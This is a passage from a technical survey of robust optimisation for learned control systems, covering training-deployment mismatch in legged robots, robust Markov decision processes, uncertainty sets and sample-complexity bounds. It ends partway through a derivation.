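# Robust optimisation and the shift between training and deployment in learned control systems

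## Training in one environment and deploying in another

Robust optimisation is a branch of mathematical optimisation for making decisions whose outcomes depend on uncertain quantities. It represents those quantities by a set of possible values, usually without probabilities, and selects the decision with the best worst-case outcome over that set. In control engineering and machine learning, the uncertain quantity is often the environment. Engineers train a controller in a simulator, or on a model fitted to recorded data, and then run it on a physical machine that behaves somewhat differently, where it may perform worse than it did in training. Robust methods guarantee a minimum level of performance if the real environment belongs to a set that the engineers specified in advance.

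### A walking robot and its simulator

The Unitree Go1 is a four-legged robot with twelve motorised joints. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026) trained a neural network to make it walk. Fifty times a second, the network receives 48 numbers: the body's velocity and rotation, the direction of gravity, the speed the user wants, the position and speed of every joint, and the network's own last output. It uses these to compute a target position for each joint. A rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next is called a *policy*, and the twelve targets are this policy's *action*. "Controller" means the same thing as "policy" and is the usual word for engineered and linear systems.

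The *state* is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next. The 48 numbers capture much of it but miss, for example, how slippery the floor is. *Transition probabilities* represent the physics by giving the chance of each possible next state for every pair of state and action. After every step the robot receives a *reward*, a number that rises when it tracks the commanded speed and falls when its feet slip, its movements jerk or a joint runs into its limit. The *return* of a run is the sum of its rewards, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γ to the power k, where γ is the *discount factor*. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz set γ to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The *effective horizon*, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter, here 100 steps or two seconds of walking. A problem with these components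 is called a *Markov decision process*.

Training ran on 4,096 simulated robots in parallel and took about three hours on one graphics card. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz then had the network walk the real Go1 without further training, which roboticists call *zero-shot transfer*. The *nominal model* is the simulator with its parameters set to their best estimates, and the *deployment environment* is the physical robot on a physical floor. V(π, M) denotes the expected return of policy π in environment M.

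### Three sources of mismatch

Some mismatch comes from wrong parameter values in the simulator, such as the mass of a leg or the friction of a foot. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, took the masses of their four-legged robot ANYmal from its design drawings and expected errors of up to about 20%, because the drawings left out cabling and electronics. Foot friction is harder to estimate because it depends on the floor. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz allowed for foot friction coefficients between 0.4 and 1.1. For a humanoid, *Loco-Loco-RL* (2026) varies joint friction by 50% in either direction and delays motor commands by up to 0.02 seconds, which is one control cycle.

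A different kind of mismatch arises when the model omits an effect altogether, so no setting of its parameters can make it accurate. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) lists many such effects, including links that bend under load, gears with play in them, and batteries whose voltage drops when the motors draw the most power. The motors of the ANYmal robot show how much one omission can matter. Hwangbo and colleagues trained one policy with an idealised motor that delivers any torque instantly, and another with an analytical motor model they had tuned for more than a week. Neither policy could take a single step on the real robot without falling. They then fitted a small neural network to less than four minutes of recordings from the real motors. Its torque predictions were off by 0.74 newton-metres on average, compared with 3.55 for the idealised motor, and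 a policy trained with it walked for five minutes without a failure.

Delay can fall under either heading. A delay described by one number is a parameter that an engineer can measure or vary. But the response time of ANYmal's motors changes with the size of the movement, and the analytical model failed even though it contained several tuned delays.

The last source is the error from fitting a model to finite data. An engineer may let the machine run, count how often each action in each state led to each next state, and use the frequencies as transition probabilities. Suppose a foot slips on 3 of 50 steps. The estimate is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to about 17%. With 60 slips in 1,000 steps, the interval narrows to roughly 5% to 8%. Nilim and El Ghaoui start from this problem in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, because the best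 policy is often very sensitive to the transition probabilities. More data narrows the interval and careful measurement corrects a wrong mass, but neither helps when the model leaves out a spring entirely.

Training tends to make any of these errors more harmful. An optimiser compares many policies inside the model and keeps the one that scores highest there, and a policy can score high because it is good or because the model overestimates its performance. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies can reach excellent simulated performance by exploiting a simulator's inaccuracies. Statisticians and financial economists have met the same effect, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) lists several names for it, including the optimiser's curse and overfitting.

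### What the mismatch costs

The cost of a mismatch depends on the policy as well as on the environment. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, measure it by the *sim-to-real gap*. With D for the deployment environment,

Gap(π) = V(best policy for D, D) − V(π, D).

Both terms refer to D, so the gap is zero when the trained policy does as well in deployment as any policy could, even if the simulator was badly wrong. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) uses the same definition.

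Chen and colleagues also use "sim-to-real gap" for the mismatch between simulator and reality. Aljalbout and colleagues call that mismatch the reality gap, and they define a separate performance gap as the absolute difference between a policy's return in simulation and its return in reality. A mediocre policy that earns 3 in both has a performance gap of zero, but if the best policy for the real environment would earn 10, the mediocre policy's sim-to-real gap is 7. An experimenter can measure the performance gap directly, but calculating the sim-to-real gap requires the best achievable return on the real machine, which is seldom known outside a proof or a simulation.

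### The worst-case objective and its condition

Let U be a set of environments, the *uncertainty set*. In the usual construction the nominal model sits at the centre and U contains every environment within a distance ρ of it, by some stated measure of distance; ρ is the *radius*. The *robust value* of a policy is the lowest expected return it gets from any environment in U:

R(π) = min { V(π, M) : M in U }.

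The robust objective is to choose the policy with the largest R(π). *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a game in which the controller commits to a policy, and an adversary who knows the policy picks the most damaging environment in the set. The adversary is a device for calculation, so the method doesn't assume that real environments are hostile. For many uncertainty sets, a recursion called the robust Bellman equation solves the game.

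The objective guarantees that if D belongs to U, then V(π, D) ≥ R(π), meaning the deployed return is at least the robust value. This follows because the minimum over a set cannot exceed the value at any of its members. The engineer doesn't need to know the probability of any environment in U, or which one is the real one. The difficulty is ensuring that U contains D. If D lies even slightly outside U, the inequality alone guarantees nothing. The guarantee also applies to the return, not the sim-to-real gap, so a policy can satisfy it and still be far from the best available.

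Methods that don't optimise for the worst case can also rely on this membership assumption. Chen and colleagues, who study training for the best average over many simulators, explicitly assume that one of those simulators represents the real environment. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing a simulator's masses or frictions is equivalent to adding an extra torque at the joints, and that the simulator's equations determine how this torque varies with the robot's state. Transfer by varying the parameters therefore requires the real discrepancy to be one of the torque functions those parameters can produce.

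An experiment by Cha and colleagues with a simulated humanoid shows what can happen when deployment conditions differ from those in training. They trained policies over varied masses, friction, damping and delays, then tested them in a different simulator at a commanded speed of 0.8 metres per second. The robot averaged 0.42 metres per second under nominal conditions and 0.17 with joint damping and friction at the extremes of the training ranges. They then added springs to the joints, an effect absent from every training simulator. Of the policies from three training runs, two collapsed completely and the third made no forward progress. The policies had been trained to maximise average performance, so they had no guarantee at the extremes of the training ranges, where the speed fell to 0.17. The springs were stiff and were chosen to expose the weakness, but even a policy trained for the worst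 case over the same ranges would have had no guarantee against them.

When the model is estimated from data, the condition can be given a probability. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) uses a record of past transitions to build an uncertainty set that contains the true parameters with probability 1−β. The resulting policy achieves at least its worst-case value with confidence 1−β. This accounts for sampling error in the environment that produced the record. If the robot's rubber feet have worn smooth since then, it is walking in a different environment, and the stated confidence no longer applies.

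### Two gaits and three rules

A small example shows how the worst-case objective differs from its main alternatives. A robot has two gaits, and the floor may be normal or slippery. The fast gait scores 10 on a normal floor and 0 on a slippery one. The slow gait scores 7 on a normal floor and 6 on a slippery one. Let p be the probability that the floor is slippery.

| Gait | Normal | Slippery | Worst return | Average return | Largest regret |
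|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 − 10p | 6 |
| Slow | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 − p | 3 |

The worst-case rule compares 0 with 6 and picks the slow gait. The average rule picks the fast gait whenever 10 − 10p exceeds 7 − p, that is, when p is below 1/3. *Domain randomisation*, which trains for the best average return over simulators with randomly drawn parameters, follows the average rule, and the engineer's sampling distribution supplies p. An engineer who makes one simulated floor in four slippery will get the fast gait, and with it a return of 0 on every slippery floor the robot meets. (Neither gait adapts. A policy with memory might detect the slip and slow down, and Chen and colleagues stress how much domain randomisation depends on that.)

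A policy's regret in a given environment is the best return available there minus the return the policy earns there. This is the sim-to-real gap, computed as though that environment were the real one. The fast gait has regret 0 on normal ground and 6 on slippery ground, and the slow gait has 3 and 0. A rule that minimises the largest regret picks the slow gait, because its largest regret is 3 and the fast gait's is 6. The worst-case rule makes the same choice here, but the two rules can differ. If the fast gait earned 14 on normal ground, the slow gait's largest regret would rise to 7 and the regret rule would switch to the fast gait, while the worst-case rule would still pick the slow one. *Regret Based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2015) notes that most robust methods for such processes have maximised the worst return.

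On normal ground the slow gait earns 3 less than the fast one. This loss of nominal performance in exchange for a better worst case is called the *price of robustness*. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on which conditions the engineer includes in the set. If the set leaves out slippery floors, the worst-case rule picks the fast gait with a robust value of 10, which does not hold on a wet floor. If the set includes sheet ice, on which both gaits earn 0, both robust values are 0 and the rule gives no basis for choosing between them. Wang and colleagues describe the same dilemma in general terms, in which a weak adversary omits shifts that will occur and an overly strong one forces the controller to prepare for unrealistic cases.

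Robustness can also come with only a small loss in performance. In *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization*, Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010) built portfolios of ten assets from 300 months of past returns. Some were exactly optimal for those returns, and others were made robust using three kinds of uncertainty set. On the original data, the exact portfolios lowered the chance of a loss by at most 2 to 3% compared with the robust ones. After each return was randomly changed by up to 2%, at least one robust portfolio beat the exact one in every comparison. This was a single random trial, though Bertsimas and colleagues call the result typical. Each portfolio was also chosen only once, whereas a walking robot acts fifty times a second and each error changes the state from which the next step starts.

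### Origins

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the worst-case rule between 1939 and 1950 as a way to decide without probabilities, by choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. In operations research, Soyster formulated optimisation problems over uncertainty sets in 1973. According to Kuhn and colleagues, the idea was then neglected until the late 1990s, when faster algorithms had made such problems practical to solve and Ben-Tal, Nemirovski, El Ghaoui and others revived it. "The Price of Robustness", by Bertsimas and Sim, followed in 2004. Control engineers had separately developed a theory of systems that stay stable and perform well when parameters vary, with work by Zames from 1966 and by Doyle and others from the 1980s. Kuhn and colleagues treat the two lines of work as independent, while Bertsimas and colleagues write that much of the motivation for robust optimisation came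 from robust control. The second account fits the 1990s revival better than it fits Soyster's 1973 work.

Satia and Lave applied the idea to Markov decision processes in 1973, the earliest such work that *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) cites. The modern theory dates from the early 2000s, with Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui. Distributionally robust optimisation, in which a probability distribution is uncertain, has a separate origin in Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Uncertain transition probabilities are also distributions, so recent authors often use the term "distributionally robust reinforcement learning".

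### What each kind of evidence can establish

Unlike an experiment, a proof covers every environment in the set, including those nobody has tried. But it cannot show that a particular robot on a particular floor meets the proof's assumptions.

In a simulation experiment, the researcher knows the test environment exactly, can change one property while holding the rest fixed, and can repeat the run thousands of times. Cha and colleagues, for example, ran 2,048 simulated humanoids for each method and condition in one of their comparisons. This control and repetition make simulation the best tool for ranking methods and for finding out which omitted effect makes a policy fail. But the simulated test environment may omit some of the same real-world effects as the simulator used for training.

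Trials on physical machines include every effect, even those nobody thought to list, so they test the membership assumption in a way that simulation cannot. Their weakness is that there are usually few of them. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz kicked their robot three times. Hwangbo and colleagues started ANYmal from nine fallen poses, and it righted itself every time. If those trials were independent, the result is still compatible at 95% confidence with a failure rate of up to 28%.

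Records of deployed systems show how a policy performs over time. In a small example, the ANYmal policies stayed in use, unmodified, for more than three months while the robot gained about 2 kilograms of equipment and a drive with a spring three times stiffer than the original. A fleet in commercial service goes through far more wear, weather and misuse than any trial plan would include. But its operator usually runs one policy at a time, so the record can show how often that policy failed, but not how a more or less cautious one would have done under the same conditions.

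## Proofs about the worst case: robust Markov decision processes

The simplest proven result about deployment is the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. It bounds how far the return of any fixed policy can fall when the transition probabilities change, given only the size of the change. It doesn't require robust training.

### A bound for every policy

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no return exceeds 1/(1−γ), and that the nominal model and the deployment environment differ only in their transition probabilities. The *total variation* between two distributions is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. Suppose that the total variation between the two environments' transition distributions is at most ρ for every state and action. Let Δ be the largest difference, over all starting states, between the policy's expected returns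 in the two environments.

The first reward is the same in both environments, so any difference comes from the next state onwards. Moving ρ of probability among next states worth between 0 and 1/(1−γ) changes the expected next value by at most ρ/(1−γ). The value of each next state also differs between the environments, by at most Δ. Both effects start one step later, which multiplies them by γ:

Δ ≤ γρ/(1−γ) + γΔ, and therefore Δ ≤ γρ/(1−γ)².

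For the walking robot, γ is 0.99 and the highest possible return is 100. If ρ is 0.01, the bound allows a loss of 99. A policy that earns 99.5 in the simulator is then guaranteed a return of only 0.5 on the real machine.

Part of the trouble is the derivation. It adds a fresh error of ρ at every step, so after 200 steps it has counted 2 units of misplaced probability, although two distributions can never differ by more than 1. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track how much probability the two environments still have in common. After t steps the overlap is at least (1−ρ) to the power t, and summing over time gives a maximum loss of

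1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−ρ)).

With the same numbers, this bound is about 49.7 instead of 99. No smaller bound holds in general, because Lobel and Parr construct a case where the loss equals it. In one environment the system stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step, and in the other it has a 0.01 chance at each step of dropping into a state with no reward and no exit. For a robot that acts fifty times a second, the drop comes after two seconds on average, so a shift of 0.01 per step is larger than it looks. With ρ = 0.001, the maximum loss falls to about 9.

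The sim-to-real gap can be twice as large. The policy that is best for the deployment environment may earn up to 49.7 less in the nominal model. The trained policy earns at least as much in the nominal model, because it is the best policy there, but it may lose another 49.7 when it moves to the deployment environment. In deployment it may therefore earn up to 99.5 less than the best policy, out of a possible 100.

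These bounds are weak because they cover every possible pair of environments, including the one with the trap. A particular robot may have no such trap within reach, or its next states may all have nearly the same value, so that moving probability between them does little harm. One has to compute the worst case for the specific problem to find out.

### The robust Bellman equation

For each state s and action a, let U(s,a) be the set of distributions over next states that the engineer considers possible. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, independently showed that the best robust value V(s) from each state solves the equation

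V(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + γ · min over p in U(s,a) of Σ p(s′)V(s′) }.

The immediate reward is r(s,a), and the sum runs over next states s′. Without the minimum, this is the ordinary Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the largest sum of immediate reward and discounted expected next value that any action can achieve. The minimum replaces that expected next value with the lowest expected value that any distribution in the set can produce.

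Value iteration solves the equation by starting from any guess for V, computing the right-hand side, and using the result as the next guess. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, their expected next values under any single distribution also differ by at most d. Taking the minimum over U(s,a) and the maximum over actions cannot increase this bound, and multiplying by γ reduces it to γd. Repeated rounds therefore make all guesses converge to one solution, and after t rounds the error is at most γ to the power t times the original error.

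With γ = 0.99 and an initial guess of zero, the error starts at no more than 100 and falls below 0.1 within 688 rounds. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) give the same guarantee for the ordinary method in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. Robustness therefore adds no rounds to this bound, only the work of finding the minimum in each round. Older robust models, from the 1970s onwards, typically required solving a linear program to find that minimum. Nilim and El Ghaoui reported in 2003 that, with a suitable choice of set, the worst-case complexity matches that of the ordinary recursion.

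It remains to show that the solution is the robust value. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) does this by fixing the controller's policy and treating the adversary as the decision-maker. In each state, the adversary's action is a choice of transition probabilities, and its reward is the negative of the controller's. This is an ordinary Markov decision process, so by the standard theory a single environment in the set is the worst for the policy from every starting state. The argument requires that the adversary can choose separately in each state, as a controller can.

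### Finding the worst distribution

For every state and action, each round finds which distribution within ρ of the nominal one has the lowest expected next value. For total variation, the adversary moves up to ρ of probability from the most valuable next states to the least valuable one, so sorting the next states by value is enough to find the answer.

Suppose an action leads to a state worth 0 with probability 0.1 and to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9, so the expected value is 9. With ρ = 0.1, the adversary moves 0.1 of probability from the good state to the bad one. The probabilities become 0.2 and 0.8, and the expected value falls to 8.

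Total variation also lets the adversary move probability to next states that have zero probability under the nominal model. If one state is worth −20, say a fall that breaks a leg, the adversary can move the 0.1 of probability there and lower the expected value to 6, even if no simulated step from the current state has ever led to that fall.

*Kullback–Leibler divergence* rules this out. For a distribution q and a nominal distribution p, it is the sum of q(s′) log(q(s′)/p(s′)), which is infinite if q gives any probability to a state that p excludes. The adversary can therefore only reweight outcomes that the nominal model already produces. Minimising over all such reweightings looks harder, but the problem has an equivalent *dual* form with a single unknown, λ. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, use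 it in their version of value iteration:

min { E_q[V] : KL(q‖p) ≤ ρ } = max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λ log E_p[exp(−V/λ)] − λρ }.

The right-hand side uses only averages under the nominal distribution, so it is enough to search over one number, λ, however many next states there are. The best λ also gives the worst distribution, which is found by multiplying each nominal probability by exp(−V(s′)/λ) and rescaling the results to sum to 1. This shifts probability smoothly towards the less valuable states.

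In the example with values 0 and 10, if ρ is 0.0444, the best λ is about 12.3, so exp(−10/λ) is 0.444. The average inside the logarithm is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.444 = 0.5, and the formula gives 8.55 − 0.55 = 8. The worst probabilities are again 0.2 and 0.8, so in this example a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.0444 gives the same worst case as a total variation radius of 0.1.

The two radii stop being equivalent when the bad outcome is rare. If its nominal probability is 0.001, the total variation set lets it rise to 0.101 and the Kullback–Leibler set only to about 0.021. Kullback–Leibler sets therefore suit an engineer who trusts the simulator about which outcomes are possible and roughly how rare they are. But once ρ reaches log(1/p), where p is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model, the adversary can put all the probability on the worst outcome that the nominal model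 allows. In the example with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, this happens at ρ = 2.3.

Another formulation replaces the uncertainty set with a penalty on how far the adversary moves from the nominal model. Gu, He and colleagues (2025) study both versions in *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation*. In the example, the adversary gains 10 for each unit of probability it moves, so with a penalty of σ per unit of total variation, it moves everything if σ is below 10 and nothing if σ is above 10. In any environment, the return is at least the computed value minus σ times the distance accumulated along the run. This guarantee weakens gradually as the deployment environment moves away from the nominal model, whereas a guarantee over a set does not apply outside that set.

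### Separate choices for states and actions

The robust Bellman equation minimises over transition distributions separately for each state and action. This gives the correct worst-case value if the uncertainty set contains every combination of those distributions, a property called *state-action rectangularity*. Under the weaker *state rectangularity*, the distributions for different states can still be chosen independently, but those for different actions in the same state may depend on one another.

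Ou and Bi (2024) explain in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* that a state-action rectangular adversary responds after observing the action, while a state-rectangular adversary must commit before the action is taken.

A small example in a survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues, also titled *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows how much this can matter. A controller picks action a or action b, and then receives 50 or 100. Action a gives 50 with probability x and otherwise 100, while action b gives 100 with probability x and otherwise 50. The value of x lies between 0.1 and 0.9. An adversary who sees the action sets x to 0.9 after a and to 0.1 after b, so the controller expects 55 either way. If the adversary has to choose x before seeing the action, the controller can toss a fair coin and expect ½(100 − 50x) + ½(50 + 50x) = 75, whatever x is.

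The controller needs the coin toss because always picking action a still gets it only 55, since the adversary knows the policy and sets x to 0.9. State-rectangular problems can therefore require randomised policies, whereas a state-action rectangular problem always has a deterministic best policy. In the equation for the state-rectangular case, the controller first chooses probabilities for all its actions, and the adversary then chooses one joint set of distributions for the whole state.

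Which assumption is more realistic depends on the system. Wang, Si and colleagues give the example of a shop that orders stock each day. Customers don't know how much the shop has ordered, yet a state-action rectangular adversary could make demand low after a large order and high after a small one. State rectangularity excludes this. For a self-driving car at a junction, they consider the stronger, state-action rectangular adversary reasonable, because turning left and turning right lead into different traffic.

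### Why the general problem is hard

Many real uncertainties link different states too. Without rectangularity, computing the worst case is NP-hard, so computer scientists expect that no algorithm can solve every instance quickly. Ou and Bi credit the proofs to 2001 work by Bagnell and colleagues and to the 2013 version of *Robust Markov Decision Processes* by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem.

Grand-Clément gives a proof in which the controller makes no decisions. It starts from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is the NP-hard problem of deciding whether, on a map of n towns joined by one-way roads, some round trip visits every town exactly once. Each town becomes a state, and the system earns a reward of 1 each time it is in the home town. The adversary chooses the probability of taking each road. The probabilities on the roads out of each town must sum to 1, as usual, and so must those on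 the roads into it.

The condition on incoming roads links the states and keeps the average time between visits home to at most n steps. The adversary lowers the return by making those visits rare. The return cannot fall below 1/(1−γⁿ), its value when there is one visit exactly every n steps, and the adversary can reach this bound only if a complete round trip exists. A fast method for computing the worst case would therefore also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem.

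The proof uses a set with a very large number of linked probabilities. A robot with three uncertain parameters is much easier to check. An engineer can try ten values of each and evaluate a given policy in all 1,000 combinations, though the true worst case may lie between the values tried. With twelve parameters, there are a trillion combinations. Finding the best policy is also harder than evaluating a given one, because the robust Bellman equation no longer applies.

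Grand-Clément gives an example of how the equation fails. A single parameter p controls the transitions out of two states, and p = 1 is worst in one state while p = 0 is worst in the other. If the run always starts in the second state, the best policy always takes the first action there. If it is equally likely to start in either state, the best policy takes each action half the time in the second state. No policy is best for both starting conditions, so no single table of best actions exists for a recursion to compute.

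### One mass in every state

An engineer can avoid the hard problem by enlarging the uncertainty set until it is rectangular. The guarantee remains valid because the minimum return over a larger set cannot be higher. But the guaranteed return may be far too low. For example, a robot has the same mass in every state, but the worst case over a rectangular set may give it a different mass in each one.

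Suppose a robot climbs a slope and then crosses a windy yard. Extra mass hurts on the slope and helps in the wind. The robot can walk upright or crouched, with these returns:

| Gait | Slope, heavy | Slope, light | Wind, heavy | Wind, light | Worst total with one mass | Worst total with a mass per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Crouched | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

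The upright gait earns 12 in total whether the robot is heavy or light. The rectangular adversary makes the robot heavy on the slope and light in the wind, which lowers the total to 8, so solving the robust Bellman equation gives the crouched gait. The robot then earns 10 instead of 12 at either mass, so pessimism has led to a worse policy as well as a lower guarantee.

The assumption is less artificial for properties such as friction, which can change from one floor tile to the next. A separate worst case for each position may therefore describe a building quite well. Most robots have both kinds of uncertainty, and a single rectangular set treats them alike.

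Researchers have therefore looked for sets that link states without making the problem hard. Mannor and colleagues limited how often the environment can depart from the nominal model, an approach they called "lightning does not strike twice". Goyal and Grand-Clément, and later Gu and colleagues, built transition probabilities from a few shared components. In Gu and colleagues' version, every next-state distribution is a weighted average of d basic distributions. The weights are known and depend on the state and action. The adversary can change only the basic distributions, each by at most ρ in total variation.

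The recursion still holds under this structure because the weights are never negative, so a change that lowers the expected value under one basic distribution cannot raise it in any state. The adversary therefore never has to trade one state off against another, and each round needs only d minimisations instead of one for every state and action. Gu and colleagues use this structure in an algorithm that learns by interacting with the nominal environment, and prove that its average shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√K over K runs. The mass in the example above doesn't fit this structure, because the same change in mass hurts on the slope and helps in the wind.

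Grand-Clément proves that rectangularity is, in a certain sense, the weakest assumption that guarantees the convenient properties of the robust Bellman equation. Methods that handle a parameter shared across states, such as mass, must therefore give up some of those properties or reformulate the problem so that they hold.

### Fixed and changing environments

So far the adversary has chosen one environment and kept it, but it could also choose again at every step. Iyengar called these *static* and *dynamic* uncertainty and, according to Suilen and colleagues, showed that the distinction doesn't affect the best robust value under state-action rectangularity. If a policy always acts the same way in a given state, the same distribution is worst on every visit, so the adversary gains nothing by changing it. A state-action rectangular guarantee therefore also covers an environment that drifts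 during a run, as long as it stays within the set at every step.

In other settings the answer depends on what the controller and the adversary can remember. Wang, Si and colleagues consider three kinds of each: those that use only the current state, those that also use the time, and those that use the whole history. The nine pairings in four settings give 36 cases, and the robust Bellman equation gives the correct value in 31. A set of environments is *convex* if it contains every mixture of its members.

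| Setting | Correct pairings | Where the equation can fail |
|---|---|---|
| State-action rectangular | 9 of 9 | Nowhere |
| State rectangular, convex set, randomised controller | 9 of 9 | Nowhere |
| State rectangular, non-convex set, randomised controller | 7 of 9 | A fixed adversary faces a controller that uses time or history |
| State rectangular, deterministic controller | 6 of 9 | The controller uses more information than the adversary |

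The failures occur because a controller with more information can learn which environment it is in, or vary its actions in a way the adversary can't match. In one counterexample, a controller repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a reward of 1 and the other to −1, and the system then returns to the start. The adversary decides at the outset which action leads to which reward. The robust Bellman equation gives a value of 0, the expected return from tossing a coin every time. But a controller with memory can toss the coin once, observe the reward, and take the good action from then on. Its expected return is γ³/(1−γ²), or about 48.8 when γ is 0.99.

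If the adversary could also choose mixtures, it would make each action good half the time. The controller would then have nothing to learn, and every policy would have value 0. This is why the convex version of the problem causes no difficulty for a randomised controller.

A robot with an unknown but constant mass resembles the counterexample more than the convex case, since it can learn about its mass by moving. Wang, Si and colleagues propose a policy that learns about a fixed environment in this way. It first tries every action in every state, estimates the transition probabilities from the results, and then follows the best policy for those estimates. They prove that its average loss per step, compared with the best policy with memory, approaches zero as the effective horizon grows.

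That horizon may have to be very long. One example is a problem with two states and two actions, in which the controller can get from either state to the other in two steps on average. The exploration phase has to last 1,024 steps before its formula gives even one sample per state and action. A phase that long corresponds to an effective horizon of about a million steps, or almost six hours of walking at fifty steps a second. The proof also assumes that the controller can always get back to any state, so it doesn't cover a robot that can break a leg while exploring.

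The adversary can also benefit from remembering the past. The walking robot's inputs leave out floor friction, so two situations with identical inputs may develop differently depending on what the robot stepped on earlier. Given only those inputs, the transition probabilities depend on history. Wang, Si and colleagues recommend a history-dependent adversary for systems with hidden variables like this. It is the most powerful adversary they consider, so it leads to the most cautious guarantees, but the robust Bellman equation gives the correct value in all twelve cases that involve it.

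## Proofs about limited data: how many samples a robust policy needs

The robust Bellman equation takes the nominal model as given, but an engineer usually has to estimate it from observed transitions. The deployment environment can differ from the estimated model because of sampling error, and because the environment may have changed since the engineer collected the data. An uncertainty set can cover either source of difference or both, but more data reduces only the sampling error.

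### Sampling error and real change

Suppose a robot's foot slips on 6% of steps on the training floor and 12% on the deployment floor. A slip rate estimated from N training steps has a standard error of √(0.06 × 0.94/N), which is 2.4 percentage points for 100 steps and 0.24 for 10,000. If we allow two standard errors for the estimate, a total variation set centred on it needs a radius of about 0.108 after 100 steps and 0.065 after 10,000 to contain the deployment floor's slip distribution. More training data cannot bring the radius below 0.06, the difference between the two slip rates.

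Most proofs about sample size treat sampling error separately from real change between training and deployment. The radius ρ of the uncertainty set covers only real change and stays fixed as data accumulate, while sampling error appears as a shortfall ε. The *sample complexity* is the number of observed transitions needed to find, with high probability, a policy whose robust value is within ε of the best from every starting state. If the deployment environment belongs to the set, that policy achieves at least the best robust value minus ε. By contrast, the set built from past transitions in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) covers only sampling error.

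### Sampling every state and action

The simplest proofs assume an idealised sampler, called a *generative model*, that takes any state and action and returns a random next state from the nominal model. The learner draws N next states for each of the S × A state-action pairs and uses the frequencies as its estimate of the nominal model. It then places a set of radius ρ around the estimate and runs robust value iteration. Chi and colleagues point out that some applications have such simulators, and that the idealised setting provides a benchmark for other settings.

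Ordinary learning, with no uncertainty set, needs about n = SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples, up to constants and logarithmic factors. Until recently nobody knew whether robustness raises or lowers this number, because the best upper bounds grew with S² and the best lower bounds with S. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the effect depends on the shape of the set. A robust policy never needs more samples than an ordinary one under total variation, but it can need many more under *chi-squared divergence*, the sum of (q(s′) − p(s′))²/p(s′) over next states. Wang and colleagues (2026) found that Kullback–Leibler sets can also require more samples.

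In the table, p is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model.

| Uncertainty set | Samples that are enough | Samples that every method needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | n | n |
| Total variation | n × min{1, (1−γ)/ρ} | n × min{1, (1−γ)/ρ} |
| Chi-squared, ρ below about 1−γ | n(1+ρ)/(1−γ) | n |
| Chi-squared, ρ from about 1−γ to 1/(1−γ) | n(1+ρ)/(1−γ) | nρ/((1−γ)(1+ρ)⁴) |
| Chi-squared, ρ above about 1/(1−γ) | n(1+ρ)/(1−γ) | nρ(1−γ)³ |
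| Kullback–Leibler, ρ below 1−γ | n × [min{exp(2ρ/p), 1+2√ρ/p, 2/p} + √ρ/(1−γ)] | n |
| Kullback–Leibler, ρ from 1−γ to 1 | n × [min{exp(2ρ/p), 1+2√ρ/p, 2/p} + √ρ/(1−γ)] | n × max{1, ρe^ρ/(1−γ), ρ²(1−γ)/p} |
| Kullback–Leibler, ρ from 1 to log(1/p) | n × [1/p + e^ρ/(1−γ)] | n × max{1, ρe^ρ/(1−γ), ρ²(1−γ)/p} |
| Kullback–Leibler, ρ at least log(1/p) | SA/p | SA/p |

Shi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both prove their lower bounds by constructing pairs of problems that have different best actions but are hard to tell apart from samples. With too few samples, every method has at least a one in eight chance of missing the target on one of the two problems.

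The full total variation rate is SA/((1−γ)²ε²) times the smaller of 1/(1−γ) and 1/ρ. For a problem with 1,000 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, ordinary learning needs about 10 billion samples, or a million for each state-action pair. Robust learning with a total variation set of ρ = 0.1 needs about a tenth as many. The ratio is more informative than the totals because the theorems leave their constants unspecified.

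### Why total variation sets need less data

The saving comes from what the adversary can do. From any state, it can move ρ of the probability to the least valuable state, so no state can be worth much more than the worst one. Let G be the difference between the highest and lowest robust values of a policy. The best state earns a reward of at most 1, and its worst-case expected next value is at most the highest value minus ρG. The worst state earns at least 0, and its next value is at least the lowest value. Subtracting one from the other gives

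G ≤ 1 + γ(1−ρ)G, and therefore G ≤ 1/(1−γ(1−ρ)).

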